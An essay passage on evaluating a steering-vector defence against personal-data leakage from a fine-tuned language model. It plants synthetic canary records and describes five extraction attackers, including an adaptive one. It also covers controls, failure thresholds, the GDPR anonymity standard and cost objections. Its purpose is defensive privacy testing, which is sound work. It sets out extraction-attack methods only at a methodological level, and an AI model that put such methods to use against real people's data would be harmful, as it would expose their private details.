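To test this, an evaluator invents 1,000 people, each with a random ten-digit phone number and an address made of random letters. Coin tosses choose 500 of them for the fine-tuning emails. Their details appear once, twice, four, eight or 16 times, with 100 people in each group. The team that builds the steering vector doesn't see any of them. The evaluator then measures how much five attackers obtain:

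| Attacker | What they know | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | A name and the four original templates | 4 per person |
| Persistent user | A name and many new phrasings | 1, 16 and 256 per person |
| Holder of a redacted email | The exact words before the secret | 1, 16 and 256 per person |
| Collector | No names | 200,000 in total |
| Adaptive attacker | How the steering works, with a similar steered model to practise on | 256 per person, after unlimited practice |

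The adaptive attacker practises on a separate group of invented people. Giving the attacker a similar model is reasonable because Gemma2-2b is public and anyone can fine-tune it on the Enron emails. The evaluator also calculates the probability of each secret directly from the steered model, which the attackers cannot do.

The test needs several controls:

- *No steering.* If the planted details don't leak from the unsteered model either, the test can't show that steering works.
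- *A random vector of the same length.* If it protects people equally well, the steering probably works by disrupting the model.
- *The 500 people left out.* Any "leak" of their details is a lucky guess or a counting error.
- *Differential privacy.* The comparison model is fine-tuned with just enough noise to match the steered model's usefulness.
- *Other data.* The evaluator checks whether any real person's details became easier to extract, and whether the service can still give out its own support address.

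The company should agree in advance on what counts as failure. The defence fails if attackers who ask about particular people extract even one planted phone number, because guessing 256 random numbers for each of 500 people would produce a correct one only about once in 78,000 tests. It also fails if any planted secret has a calculated probability above one in 25,000 for any tested prompt, even if the model never output it, because 256 outputs would then reveal it about 1% of the time. If the privately trained model leaks less than the steered one, steering may still be worthwhile, but only for a company that can't retrain.

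If no details leak for any of the 500 planted people, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the share of similar people exposed at 0.6%. For those whose details appeared only once, the limit is 3%. A company with 100,000 customers could still be exposing up to 600 of them, so it should not advertise zero leakage. All 500 planted people also share one fine-tuning run and one steering vector, so the evaluator would ideally repeat the test with other runs and vectors.

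The evaluator doesn't need a separate attack on the weights, because the results without steering already show what someone who stole them could extract.

### The legal standard in Europe

European law applies a similar test, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover data that nobody can link to a person. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets two conditions for treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking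 into account the cost, time and available technology.

The opinion matches several of the steps above. The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The assessment must consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. Regulators may expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only employees can use. The EDPB also states that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it included.

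Steering would probably not make a model anonymous by this standard. It leaves the memorised data in the weights, and according to the opinion, measures applied to a model's outputs may not protect against direct extraction. This would not make the model illegal, but the company would have to comply with the GDPR when using it.

The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July 2026, still focus on what is likely in practice. They would have organisations judge anonymity from the perspective of each party that might hold the data. They cite a court case about a press release, where the judges had to consider the skills of investigative journalists because journalists were the intended readers. By the same reasoning, a developer who publishes a model's weights should expect skilled attackers. Another test in the guidelines is whether an attack's answers are precise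 and reliable enough to single somebody out. By that test, a long list of wrong phone numbers would presumably be less serious if the attacker can't check them. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

France's regulator, CNIL, applies the idea to whole systems. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* accepts that, even if a model is not anonymous, safeguards around it may sometimes take the use of the system outside the GDPR. A provider who claims this must document the analysis and include the results of attacks on the system. A steering defence might qualify, but a test in which nobody tried to get around it would be weak support for the claim.

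### Are such tests too costly and unrealistic?

Developers can reasonably object that testing against a strong adversary takes too much computation. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that unlearning is pointless if checking the unlearned model takes much more computation than retraining it. Naderloui and colleagues concede that their attack may be impractical for large language models, because it requires training dozens of models for comparison.

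This is a good argument against repeating the full procedure for every deletion request. A developer could instead test a method thoroughly once, on a smaller model or in fine-tuning, and run less demanding checks afterwards. But that works only if the method behaves similarly on new data. In the competition, some entries did much worse when the organisers applied them to a second dataset with little or no retuning.

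Much of the procedure also takes fairly little compute. Extraction tests need no comparison models, and a developer who plants canaries once can use them to test every later edit, steering vector or unlearning method. Aerni and colleagues mention a method by Steinke and colleagues that tests canaries with a single training run, although 64 runs give a tighter estimate.

The other objection is that nobody will face the worst case, so designing for it makes models worse for no benefit. Aerni and colleagues partly agree. Some audits of differential privacy let the attacker choose the whole training set, but their tests look for the most exposed record in ordinary data. CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled photographs and near-duplicates. When they gave every mislabelled canary an identical copy with the same wrong label in the training data, the attack on SELENA identified 99.7% of the canaries. They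 left this figure out of their main results because they found no such pairs in the real data.

An evaluator of PII defences can apply the same rule by testing only conditions that some real person meets. For example, an ordinary employee might have a rare name and a phone number at the bottom of every email, and would probably be among the most exposed people in the company's data.
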